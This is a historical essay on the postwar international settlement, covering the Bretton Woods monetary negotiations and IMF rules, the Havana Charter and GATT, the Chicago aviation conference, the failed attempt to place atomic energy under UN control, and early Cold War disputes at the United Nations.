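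The planners were less united on whether economic disorder had caused the war. American officials thought the Depression and discriminatory trade had contributed to German and Japanese aggression. But Hamilton also quotes a leading British planner who thought people exaggerated the role of economic motives in causing wars. The case for new rules did not depend on the answer, since hardly anyone wanted another decade like the 1930s, even if it did not lead to war.

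### Keynes's union and White's fund

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who was advising the British Treasury, began his plan after the Ministry of Information asked him in November 1940 to answer German propaganda for a "New Order". Harry Dexter White wrote the rival plan at the American Treasury. According to office legend, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau dreamed of an international currency one night in December 1941 and rang White in the morning to ask for a memorandum. Raymond Mikesell, an economist who joined White's division in 1942, tells this story in his memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994).

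Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, in effect a bank for central banks. If Britain bought $100 million more from the United States than it sold there, the union would debit Britain's account and credit America's by that amount in a new unit, bancor. Members would not have to pay in capital first, because the overdraft itself would create the money. Each country could overdraw up to a quota based on its prewar trade. The union would charge interest on large credit balances as well as on overdrafts, which The Spectator (1944) called the revolutionary feature of the plan. Its board could require a heavy debtor to devalue, and could discuss with a heavy creditor whether to raise its currency's value or lower its import barriers.

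White wanted a fund with subscribed capital of about $5 billion. Members would contribute gold, their own currency and securities, and a member in deficit would buy the foreign currency it needed from the fund. The Spectator (1943) reported that White's formula for quotas used gold holdings, national income and the balance of payments. Keynes and White had each chosen a measure that suited his own country, since Britain traded heavily and the United States held most of the gold.

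The Americans objected most to the size of the bill. The union put no limit on the credit that a surplus country might have to accept, except the total that everyone else could overdraw. On the American Treasury's figures, quotas would have come to about $38 billion, of which $8 billion was American, so the most the United States could have had to supply was

$$38-8=30\ \text{billion dollars.}$$

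One of Mikesell's colleagues pointed out that by the same logic Iceland, with a national product of $100 million, would be committed to lending nearly 300 times that sum. The legal maximum was a poor guide because a country builds up credits only by selling more than it buys, and Iceland could not have exported 300 times its annual output. The British similarly argued that the United States could limit its surplus if it wished and would not be the world's only creditor. American fears still had some basis, because Europe needed far more American goods after the war than it could pay for. Under the Marshall Plan alone, the United States later gave away about $13 billion, more than twice the capital of White's fund.

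Mikesell, who worked for White, considered Keynes's plan technically superior as a way of financing deficits. Under White's plan, a member had to borrow the specific currency it was short of, so a country could have an overall surplus and still run out of dollars. Keynes tried to fix this by proposing that the fund lend an international unit that members could convert into any currency. White refused because he saw this as a way of introducing Keynes's clearing union indirectly.

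White also made concessions. His draft of April 1942 would have let the fund disapprove a member's domestic monetary policy and would have committed members to start lowering trade barriers within a year. Colleagues in other departments objected, and he dropped most of this. Some American economists wanted looser rules on exchange rates than he did. But automatic credit on Keynes's scale was unacceptable in Washington from the start, and Britain could not insist on it because it needed an American loan. The principle of the clearing union was therefore barely a realistic alternative, although many details of the fund were still open.

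| | Keynes's union | White's fund | Agreed in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Overdrafts in bancor | Members' subscriptions | Members' subscriptions |
| Total quotas | About $38 billion, on American estimates | $5 billion or more | $8.8 billion |
| Most the US must supply | About $30 billion | Its subscription | $2.75 billion |
| Pressure on creditors | Charges on large credit balances | Scarce-currency clause, added in 1943 | Scarce-currency clause |

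British and American experts settled the main points in a joint statement published in April 1944. The Bretton Woods conference could then finish in three weeks. Smaller delegations bargained over their quotas, but the Americans, British and Canadians quickly rejected motions that conflicted with the statement. The conference also approved a World Bank to lend for reconstruction and development, with much less dispute.

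### The Bretton Woods rules

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required each member to declare a par value for its currency, either in gold or in dollars at their gold weight on 1 July 1944, a thirty-fifth of an ounce each. Members also had to keep the exchange rate in ordinary currency dealings in their territories within 1 per cent of parity. Sterling's parity was $4.03, so when the pound fell towards $3.99 the Bank of England had to buy pounds with dollars.

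The IMF's Articles of Agreement exempted a country from policing exchange rates if it freely bought and sold gold for international settlements near the official price. The US Treasury did this for foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce, so other currencies were pegged to the dollar and the dollar to gold. Selling gold was one permitted way for the United States to meet its exchange-rate obligation, and it stopped the sales in 1971.

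A member could change its parity only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles do not define. For the first 10 per cent of change from the original parity, the member had to consult the Fund, but the Fund could not object. For the next 10 per cent, the Fund could object, but had to answer within 72 hours if the member asked. For larger changes it could take longer. If the Fund agreed that the disequilibrium existed, it had to consent, and it could not object on the grounds of the member's social or political policies. A member that went ahead against a valid objection lost access to the Fund's money and might eventually have to leave. When Britain cut the pound to $2.80 in September 1949, a fall of about 30 per cent, the Fund agreed with roughly a day's notice.

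A member's quota determined how much it paid into the Fund and how much it could take out. It paid a quarter of its quota in gold, or a tenth of its official gold and dollar holdings if that was less, and the rest in its own currency. It could then use more of its own currency to buy foreign currency, normally up to a quarter of its quota in any twelve months, until the Fund's holdings of the member's currency reached twice the quota. A country with India's quota of $400 million that had paid a full quarter in gold could normally buy $100 million a year, up to a total of $500 million after five years. The Fund's charges rose with the amount borrowed and the length of the loan, which pushed members to repay.

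Capital controls protected governments' freedom to set interest rates for domestic purposes. Without controls, if a government with a fixed exchange rate lowers interest rates to fight unemployment, investors may move their money abroad, and the central bank then has to raise rates back or run out of reserves. The Articles therefore let members restrict capital movements for as long as they liked, though members could not normally restrict payments for goods and services after a postwar transition. The Fund could also ask a member to impose capital controls, and could stop lending to it if it refused.

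The only rule for creditors was the scarce-currency clause. If demand for a currency seriously threatened the Fund's ability to supply it, the Fund had to declare it scarce and ration it, and other members could then limit their dealings in that currency. This would have let them discriminate against American exports if the United States ran a large surplus and did not spend or lend it. The clause embarrassed the American delegation, which was demanding an end to discrimination everywhere else. White defended it by saying the Fund would never need to use it on the dollar.

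The Fund never declared the dollar scarce, even at the height of the postwar dollar shortage. It lent sparingly, so it did not run out of dollars, and most members could restrict dollar payments anyway under the transitional rules. Hamilton is right that the first plans would have made surplus countries share the cost of adjustment, but little of that remained in the final text. Debtors could now devalue instead of deflating, an improvement on the gold standard, but creditors were still nearly as free as before to do nothing.

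### America's share of the votes

Each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. The American quota of $2,750 million was therefore worth 27,500 votes. The 44 quotas in the Articles add up to $8,800 million, so if every country on the list had joined, the American share would have been

$$\frac{250+27{,}500}{44\times 250+88{,}000}=\frac{27{,}750}{99{,}000}\approx 28.0\ \text{per cent.}$$

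An amendment to the Fund's Articles needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding four fifths of the votes. The United States could block any amendment alone, because the other 43 countries together held only 72 per cent. The same four-fifths rule let it veto changes in quotas, and so any attempt to dilute its share. Britain, with 13.4 per cent, needed allies to block either. The United States was in effect the only country with a veto over amendments, whereas the UN Charter gave one to five countries.

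The United States could not pass anything by itself, because ordinary decisions required a majority of the votes cast. Every member with at least a tenth of total quotas could also veto a uniform change in all par values, which would have altered the official price of gold. On the original list, these members were the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union never took up its place. Its delegates had obtained the third-largest quota, $1,200 million, but at Bretton Woods they spoke mainly about gold payments and the duty to supply information. The Articles required members to report their gold holdings and production, which Moscow treated as secrets, and exchange rates mattered little to a state that ran its own foreign trade. It is hard to establish whether these objections were decisive or Stalin had come to distrust the whole arrangement. The Soviet Union had still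 not signed when the deadline passed on 31 December 1945. Australia also missed the deadline but joined in 1947, so later entry was possible. Without the Soviet quota, the American share on the original list rises to 32 per cent.

### A slow start

The American Congress approved the Fund and the Bank in the summer of 1945, by 345 votes to 18 in the House and 61 to 16 in the Senate. The Articles took effect that December, the same month the United States agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion. In return, Britain had to make sterling convertible within a year of the loan's start, letting foreigners change the pounds they earned from current trade into dollars. The Fund's own rules set no firm date for convertibility.

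Britain made sterling convertible into dollars on 15 July 1947, as required. Holders of sterling all over the world rushed to exchange their pounds for dollars, because the United States was the main place to buy food and machinery. By 20 August most of the loan was gone, and Britain suspended convertibility. Triffin (1956), in *International Currency and Reserve Plans*, wrote that the dollar shortage had long since ended the hopes of Bretton Woods. Western Europe's main currencies did not become convertible for foreigners until the end of 1958. For its first decade, the Fund therefore remained in place legally but only partly worked as intended.

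### The trade charter

Trade negotiators started from the American Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the president cut individual tariffs by up to half in exchange for similar cuts abroad, without going back to Congress for each deal. Congress granted this power for three years, then kept renewing it for fixed terms. Toye shows in *The International Trade Organization* that the idea of many countries bargaining at once, inside a permanent organisation, owed much to British officials. James Meade, a wartime government economist, designed a "commercial union" to go with Keynes's clearing union. The British hoped that joint talks would stop the Americans from playing Commonwealth countries off against one another, and they wanted to write the escape clauses themselves.

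The main quarrel was over imperial preference, the lower tariffs that Britain and the Commonwealth charged on one another's goods. The American government regarded it as discrimination and wanted it abolished. The British government answered that the United States would first have to cut its own high tariffs substantially. Britain endorsed the American proposals for a trade organisation in December 1945 as a condition of the loan, but the argument over preferences went on for two more years.

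More countries then joined the talks and asked for different things. At the first preparatory meeting, in London in late 1946, India, China, Lebanon, Brazil and Chile argued that poor countries should be free to use import quotas while they built up industry. The Americans drafted a chapter on economic development, under which the new organisation would judge requests for protection. In 1947 the talks moved to Geneva, where 23 governments revised the charter and bargained over tariffs at the same time. *More GATT Negotiating History* (2017) puts the delegations and their staff at about 760 people. Poor countries won further exceptions. Britain became more cautious after the convertibility crisis that summer and warned it would have to keep restricting imports for some time.

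Fifty-three governments signed the Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization in March 1948. It covered employment, development, investment, cartels and commodity agreements as well as tariffs, and gave each member one vote. It restricted import quotas, with exceptions for countries with balance-of-payments problems and, under certain conditions, for countries building new industries.

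Toye largely accepts the explanation that the economist William Diebold gave at the time. Protectionists disliked the charter for lowering trade barriers, while free traders disliked it for permitting so many. The exceptions that had won over other governments thus lost it support among American businesses. Toye complains, fairly, that writers on the subject tend to treat the poorer countries' demands as a nuisance. Those countries had good reason to think that rules written for established industrial powers would keep them exporting raw materials.

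Truman (1949) asked Congress on 28 April to authorise American membership, but it never did, and by the end of 1950 his administration had stopped trying. The State Department's *Concern of the Department of State regarding the renewal by the Congress*, a list of documents from those last weeks, groups the decision with the department's worries about renewing the 1934 act again. That suggests officials were protecting the power they already had under it. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States, and the charter lapsed.

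Exceptions may not fully explain the Havana Charter's failure. The Fund's Articles also had many exceptions (the transition period, capital controls, the scarce-currency clause), and Congress approved the Articles by large majorities. But it voted on the Fund in 1945, when the war in the Pacific was still on and public interest in international organisation was near its peak. The charter reached Congress four years later, when Europe had split and Washington had other ways to help its allies. No charter was ready in 1945, so no one can say whether Congress would have accepted one then.

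### Why the General Agreement lasted

Meanwhile, the 23 governments negotiating tariffs in Geneva had completed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in October 1947. They did not want to wait for the charter before lowering tariffs, and they intended the charter to replace most of the GATT's general rules once it took effect. The GATT was a contract between governments. It had no organisation of its own, and its participants were called "contracting parties" rather than members.

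Under GATT, countries bargained over tariffs in pairs, usually on goods for which one was the other's main supplier. If the United States cut its duty on Australian wool and Australia cut its duty on American tobacco, each had to give the same lower duty to every other party to the agreement, and could not raise it again without offering compensation. The Geneva round produced about 45,000 such concessions.

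The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was easy to adopt. Truman could bring it into force under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, without the vote in Congress that the charter of the proposed International Trade Organization needed. Governments applied the agreement provisionally from January 1948, under a protocol that required them to follow its general rules only so far as their existing laws allowed. A country could therefore join without repealing its existing protective laws, and could leave on 60 days' notice.

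Leaving was hard in practice, though, because a country that left lost its claim to all the other members' tariff cuts, and its exporters would have noticed at once. Each new party brought more cuts, which made membership more valuable. Levitsky and Murillo describe this kind of self-reinforcement. The agreement also avoided subjects such as employment policy and foreign investment, which had drawn opposition to the charter.

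The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had weaker institutions and a narrower scope than the Havana Charter, but its tariff commitments were exact, binding and valuable to particular firms. A text that was as easy to sign but lacked those commitments would probably have attracted little loyalty. The agreement also benefited from the charter's failure and may have contributed to it, because American exporters had less reason to fight for the rest of the charter once the Geneva tariff cuts were in force. The agreement was a stopgap, but it remained in place until the World Trade Organization took over its work in 1995.

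### The Chicago bargain on aviation

The United States came out of the war with most of the world's long-range transport aircraft, and its airlines were still flying while Europe's were mostly grounded. It wanted what delegates called "freedom in the air", with few limits on where airlines flew and how often. Britain wanted "order in the air", with an international authority to share out routes and control fares, because it expected that American airlines would otherwise take the market. Canada tried to mediate; according to IFATCA's *Back to the Future* (2024), it had prepared a compromise draft by March 1944. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body should run the main routes itself.

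The civil aviation conference opened in Chicago on 1 November 1944. By 20 November it was deadlocked, and Roosevelt and Churchill exchanged telegrams over the following days without finding a compromise. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization's own history of the conference, from which the organization emerged, the Americans then proposed putting commercial rights into separate agreements that governments could choose whether to sign.

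One of these agreements covered the first two "freedoms of the air": to fly across a country without landing, and to land there for fuel or repairs. The Evening Post's *20 Years' Advance* (1944) reported Britain's announcement that it would sign. The other agreement added the commercial rights to carry passengers from an airline's home country to another, to bring them back, and to carry them between two foreign countries along the way. Few governments accepted it, and the United States itself gave notice of withdrawal in 1946.

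The main treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, confirmed that each state controls the air above its territory and that no scheduled airline may fly there without permission. Neither side had wanted to give up this control. *Aviation Conference*, a press report of the time, records that the chief American delegate, Adolf Berle, said in his opening statement that air differs from the sea because it is subject to national sovereignty. Countries therefore had to trade landing rights in pairs. Britain and the United States made their deal in Bermuda in February 1946. It let airlines decide how often to fly, subject to later review, but required both governments to approve the fares. Many other pairs of countries copied it.

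The technical committees had an easier time. Ten subcommittees drafted standards on matters such as air traffic control, pilots' licences and weather reports, and Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, joked that everybody was against bad weather. They could build on the work of a commission created by a 1919 air convention, to which 33 states had belonged and whose secretary general advised the conference. Common standards were also easier to agree on than commercial rights, because shared signals made both British and American pilots safer, while British and American airlines competed for the same passengers.

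The convention made the standards easy to revise. ICAO's council can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of member states object, so no single state has a veto. A state that cannot or will not comply must tell ICAO how its practice differs, so that airlines and other governments know what to expect. Members must recognise one another's pilot licences and aircraft certificates if these meet the minimum standards. They may refuse those that don't, so a government that ignores the standards risks its airlines' access to foreign airports.

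A provisional organisation started work in Montreal in 1945, without waiting for the convention to be ratified. The convention took effect on 4 April 1947, after the 26th ratification, according to AirlineGeeks' *80 Years of Commercial Aviation* (2024). The Soviet Union was again absent. It had recalled its delegation on the way to Chicago, officially because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland would be there. The conference left a seat on the interim council open for the Soviet Union, which joined in 1970. The standards worked without it for 23 years, partly because few foreign airlines flew over Soviet territory.

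## The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, twenty days after the delegates at San Francisco had signed the Charter. The Charter has a general article on regulating armaments but does not mention atomic weapons, because hardly anyone at the conference knew they were about to exist. On 25 April, the day the conference opened, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had raised with Truman the problem of governing them. But Truman still had a war to finish. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study written partly to draw lessons for AI, finds little serious thought about control in Washington until after Hiroshima.

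The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks before an arms race began. Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr thought he had impressed him. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a serious crime. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information and an international body to carry out inspections.

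On 15 November 1945, three months after the bomb became public, the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. Vannevar Bush had by then drafted a plan in stages. Governments would first share basic science, then admit inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In December Secretary of State James Byrnes took a version of the plan to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

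According to a United Nations record, Britain submitted the resolution to create the UN Atomic Energy Commission on behalf of six governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 January 1946 as its first resolution. The commission had twelve members, the eleven on the Security Council plus Canada, and could only make recommendations.

### Why the consultants wanted ownership

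Byrnes needed an American position for the Commission, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a federal electricity authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the others the science and did most of the drafting. After about seven weeks they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

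In its letter introducing the report, Acheson's committee saw little hope in the obvious scheme, under which every nation would promise not to make bombs and an agency with "merely police-like powers" would check. Mining uranium, refining it and running a reactor are much the same work whether the owner wants electricity or bombs. An inspector in a national plant would have to notice a small diversion of material, or guess the intentions of people who knew the plant better than he did. Meanwhile, each nation could legally build up most of what it needed for a bomb and expel the inspectors when it was ready.

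The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Any other uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would have to find it but not prove what its owner intended. The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff would know as much as anyone they might have to catch. Nations would keep the safer activities, such as running power stations on fuel from the Authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency later inspected plants that nations owned, which is closer to the scheme the consultants had rejected.

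The line between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on denaturing, Oppenheimer's idea of mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel so that it would still run a reactor but would not explode. The report conceded that a nation with enough skill and equipment could remove the added isotope. Even so, other scientists attacked the idea within weeks. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, announced that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had convened scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that denaturing is technically impossible is right in practice for plutonium but too harsh for uranium, since diluted uranium is useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it again.

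The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized what was on their soil, no country would hold everything.

Acheson's committee was more worried about the transition. In its letter, it estimated that disclosing the information needed just to discuss the plan at the UN could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The United States would share the remaining scientific knowledge when the Authority came into existence, industrial know-how when the Authority took over production, and bomb design last. The Authority would take control of mines, plants and weapons in a similar order. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the committee left the date to the American government.

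### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan and obtained the power to change it. He presented his version on 14 June.

Bernard Baruch proposed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He wanted Soviet resources surveyed before the United States gave up anything comparable. He also proposed that the Authority own less than the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had recommended, and that private companies do more of the mining and refining, under licence or inspection.

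Baruch's critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and a UN veto could not stop them. Baruch's demand to remove the veto in such cases nevertheless put the treaty at risk, because the Soviet Union could refuse to ratify it. He had also told the American public that the point was essential, so he had little room to drop it.

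Andrei Gromyko replied on 19 June with a convention to ban atomic weapons. Governments would promise never to make or use them, and would destroy existing weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of the convention taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto would apply.

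### Who moves first

Each government proposed an order of steps in which the other took the larger risk first.

| Step | Who gives up most | Danger if the other side then stops |
|---|---|---|
| American plan: survey of uranium and plants | Soviet Union | The United States still has its bombs and knows where Soviet plants are |
| American plan: transfer of plants and know-how | United States | The Soviet Union can build its own bomb sooner |
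| American plan: end of the national bomb stock | United States | A hidden Soviet programme would face no American bombs, though inspectors would be at work |
| Soviet plan: destruction of bombs within three months | United States | The United States has disarmed before anyone has tested the inspection |
| Soviet plan: supervision under the Security Council | Both | A permanent member that cheats can veto action against itself |

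Suppose a government gains *B* from completed control, compared with having no agreement, and loses *L* if it takes a step and the other side then walks away. If *p* is the chance that the other side carries on to the end, the step is worth taking when

$$pB>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{B+L}.$$

If the Soviet government expected to lose three times as much from an abandoned survey as it would gain from completed international control, agreeing made sense only if it was more than 75 per cent sure that the Americans would carry out the whole plan, and nobody in the Soviet government was that sure in 1946.

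The survey would have shown American planners where to attack the Soviet bomb programme. They had great trouble choosing targets because they didn't know where its plants were. Wallace complained to Truman in July that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Gromyko's sequence was also dangerous for the United States, which was counting on its bombs to offset the larger Soviet army and would have given them up in return for a promise.

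Smaller steps can help, because each one puts less at risk and shows whether the other side keeps its word. The consultants' plan to spread plants among countries would also have reduced the loss if the agreement had collapsed late. But some steps cannot be reversed. Although a government can take back a reactor on its own soil, it can't make a rival forget where a factory is or how to separate uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have been thorough enough to reassure the Americans without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow.

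The inequality holds only for a government that wants international control. If a government would rather have its own bombs than live in a world where nobody has any, *B* is zero or less, and it will not join, whatever order the steps come in.

### Two votes and a slow death

Sources differ on when and where the plan failed. On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening. The abstentions did not block the report. Zaidi and Dafoe at one point mistakenly place the decisive vote in the Security Council and describe the two abstentions as an effective veto. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, noted that the report included Baruch's ban on vetoing punishments, and that observers expected Gromyko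 to fight it in the Security Council.

According to the Australian cable, Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council's system, that its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that it did not make banning atomic weapons the first step. The Council was still discussing the report the following February, according to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947).

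Talks continued for more than a year without resolving the disagreement. In May 1948 the Commission's majority sent the Council a third report, which recommended that the Commission suspend its work until the great powers found some basis for agreement.

On 22 June 1948 the Council voted on an American resolution approving the majority's proposals. The record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) shows nine votes for and two against, from the Soviet Union and Ukraine. The Soviet vote vetoed it. Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko denied that this was a procedural matter, which meant he could have vetoed it too, but he abstained and the Canadian resolution passed by nine votes to none.

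The two sides were still arguing about whether control or the ban on atomic weapons should come first. Dmitri Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, said that when governments discussed banning poison gas, nobody had insisted on controlling the world's chemical industry first. He compared the American plan to butchers in Chicago who would accept a ban on slaughtering cattle only after someone had established control over the ore used to make their knives. Colombia's delegate answered that without a control body nobody could check whether a government had destroyed its weapons, and that the Assembly's founding resolution had listed control before elimination. The Colombian's practical argument was stronger. The 1925 agreement on gas banned its use in war but did not stop governments from making and storing it, so it was a poor model for a treaty meant to abolish a weapon.

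The Soviet veto stopped the Council from approving the suspension, so the Council's president concluded that the Commission was still responsible for the question. In November the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan, which could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Commission last met in July 1949, then existed in law but did nothing for two and a half years, until the Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

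### Secrecy, spies and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a month after the Commission's final meeting. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Groves had usually told people it would take the Soviets twenty years. Bush and Conant's estimate of September 1944 was much closer, about a year too short.

Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for the influence of the worse estimate. Groves controlled the information, so he could win an argument by pointing out how little his opponents knew. He counted on an Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's uranium ore, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of output. But he kept the effort secret, so few people could question whether it would work. Wartime rules had also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from pressing their doubts. Military planners were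 poorly informed too. One plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but even at the end of that year the United States had only about seven.

Much of what Groves guarded had already reached Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed on information about the bomb. In August 1945 the American government also published an official history of the project, with Groves's approval, and the Soviet secret police found it useful enough to have 30,000 copies of a translation printed. The Americans were treating technical knowledge as a concession to release in stages, but the Soviets had already obtained some of the most useful parts without giving anything in return. Disclosure would therefore have harmed the United States less than Acheson's committee feared, but offering it also gave Moscow less reason to agree.

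The spying also did political damage. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the consultants were at work, and support for sharing anything with Moscow fell. Historians disagree about how far the affair changed American policy, because quarrels over Poland, Iran and Turkey were already pushing it in the same direction.

Some Americans wanted to preserve the monopoly by force. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept Baruch's plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe think a preventive attack was a serious idea but unlikely to happen. The public was tired of war, the air force lacked targets, and the United States had only thirteen bombs at the end of 1947 and about fifty a year later.

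### Support that was wide and thin

International control had wide backing, from the president to the scientists' new lobbying groups, but much of it was weak and some was insincere. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his department and away from Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe, following most historians, write that Baruch preferred no agreement to one with real concessions, because he expected American superiority to last for decades. Truman was interested in early 1946 but had lost interest by the middle of the year, and his administration then negotiated mainly to make sure that Moscow got the blame for any failure. Historians think that Gromyko's plan was also written for propaganda, and perhaps to draw out information about the American programme.

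Zaidi and Dafoe credit domestic pressure with committing Truman to the principle of international control in late 1945, but polls showed much less public support for the kind of institution that might have achieved this aim than for the aim itself. In September about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October 67 per cent wanted the main powers to agree never to use the bomb in war, but only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council.

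The scientists had more influence on the Acheson–Lilienthal report than on the decisions that followed. Oppenheimer was essential to writing it, but Truman disliked him after a single meeting, and neither Oppenheimer nor his colleagues had a part in the choice of Baruch. Many scientists also spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control of America's own atomic programme, which left them less time to examine the international plan.

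### Could it have succeeded?

Those who think a chance was lost can point to choices that might have gone differently. Roosevelt could have followed Bohr's advice and approached Stalin before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman could have chosen an envoy who believed in the consultants' plan. That envoy would probably have given up the attack on the veto, and might have offered an early American concession, such as a halt in making bombs, in return for the Soviet survey.

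Gromyko's objections suggest that dropping Baruch's amendments would not have been enough. It would have answered his complaint about the veto, but not his demand to prohibit the weapons first, because the original report also let the United States go on making bombs during the transition. Soviet delegates were still making that demand in June 1948. Foreign inspectors would also still have been unwelcome in Stalin's Soviet Union.

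Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the attempt fail. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. American officials thought they needed theirs to defend Europe with a shrinking army, and most expected to win an arms race and so did not fear one. Zaidi and Dafoe think drastically different conditions might have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who cared far more about the distant future.

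They acknowledge that their evidence is better for Washington than for Moscow. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not either, but this is an old man's recollection, and it conveniently divides the blame between the two sides. Nobody offered Stalin terms that required as much of the United States as of the Soviet Union at the first step, so his rejection of Baruch's plan is weak evidence of how he would have answered a fairer one. His bomb programme is stronger evidence, because he paid for it out of a ruined economy and kept it going throughout the talks.

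The second reading is therefore more likely to be right, at least from the summer of 1946. Two governments put forward plans, so international control was a serious proposal, but neither seems to have wanted it more than it wanted bombs. The period before Hiroshima is harder to judge, because no American or British leader approached the Soviet government directly about control and the Soviet programme was still small. Even then, Stalin had spies at Los Alamos and would have known how much any offer left out.

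## How the Cold War remade the settlement, 1946–1955

The planners of 1944 expected the great powers to run one security system and one monetary system for the whole world. By the end of 1950, American troops under a UN flag were fighting Chinese troops in Korea. A government that controlled little more than Taiwan held China's seat on the Security Council, which still had no forces of its own. Western Europe relied partly on American grants that nobody had proposed at Bretton Woods, and ten European countries had joined the United States and Canada in a military alliance.

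### The forces that never arrived

Article 43 of the Charter left the size and type of the Security Council's forces to later agreements. In February 1946 the Council told its Military Staff Committee to study what the article required, and a year later it set a deadline of 30 April 1947. The committee submitted a draft of general principles by that date. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a digest of practice under the article, prints the draft with the rival versions of the disputed clauses.

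The officers agreed that the forces would consist of national units, that the permanent members would supply most of them at first, and that nobody would press a country to enlarge its army for the purpose. They disagreed about what each permanent member should supply. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in their mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in strength and composition, with exceptions only by special decision of the Council.

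Under strict equality, no permanent member could have contributed more than the weakest one could. If the member with the fewest bombers could spare 50, the five together would supply 250, however many the Americans had. Under the other text, the United States could have provided most of the ships and long-range aircraft, and the Council would have depended on it for any distant operation. The Soviet delegation also wanted troops back in their own countries within 30 to 90 days of finishing a task. The other delegations would have let them return to places named in the agreements, which might include bases abroad. On another question, the United States and Britain sided with the Soviet Union, rejecting a text from China and France that would have let them take their units back in a national emergency.

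The Harvard Crimson reported that at the end of June 1947 the American delegation suggested a force of 3,800 warplanes, 20 divisions, three battleships and six aircraft carriers. The Soviet officers gave no figures because they wanted agreement on principles first. The Council adjourned its discussion of contributions on 15 July without settling the question and never returned to it.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar blame Cold War tensions for the committee's failure and consider it effectively defunct by 1948. The tensions clearly mattered, but the scheme had other weaknesses. The British chiefs of staff already disliked earmarking troops in 1944, and the veto meant the force could never have acted against a permanent member. Governments had little reason to make large concessions for a force that could act only in small wars that all five powers wanted to stop.

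### Sixteen new members in one day

A country needed the Security Council's recommendation to join the United Nations, and any permanent member could veto it. By 30 June 1947 the Council had recommended four of eleven applicants, according to the United Nations' *The Security Council*. The Soviet Union vetoed applicants friendly to the West. The United States and its friends withheld their votes from Soviet allies, which fell short of the required seven. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to six, that a government could not make its vote for one applicant conditional on the admission of others. After Indonesia joined in September 1950 as the sixtieth member, no other country was admitted for five years.

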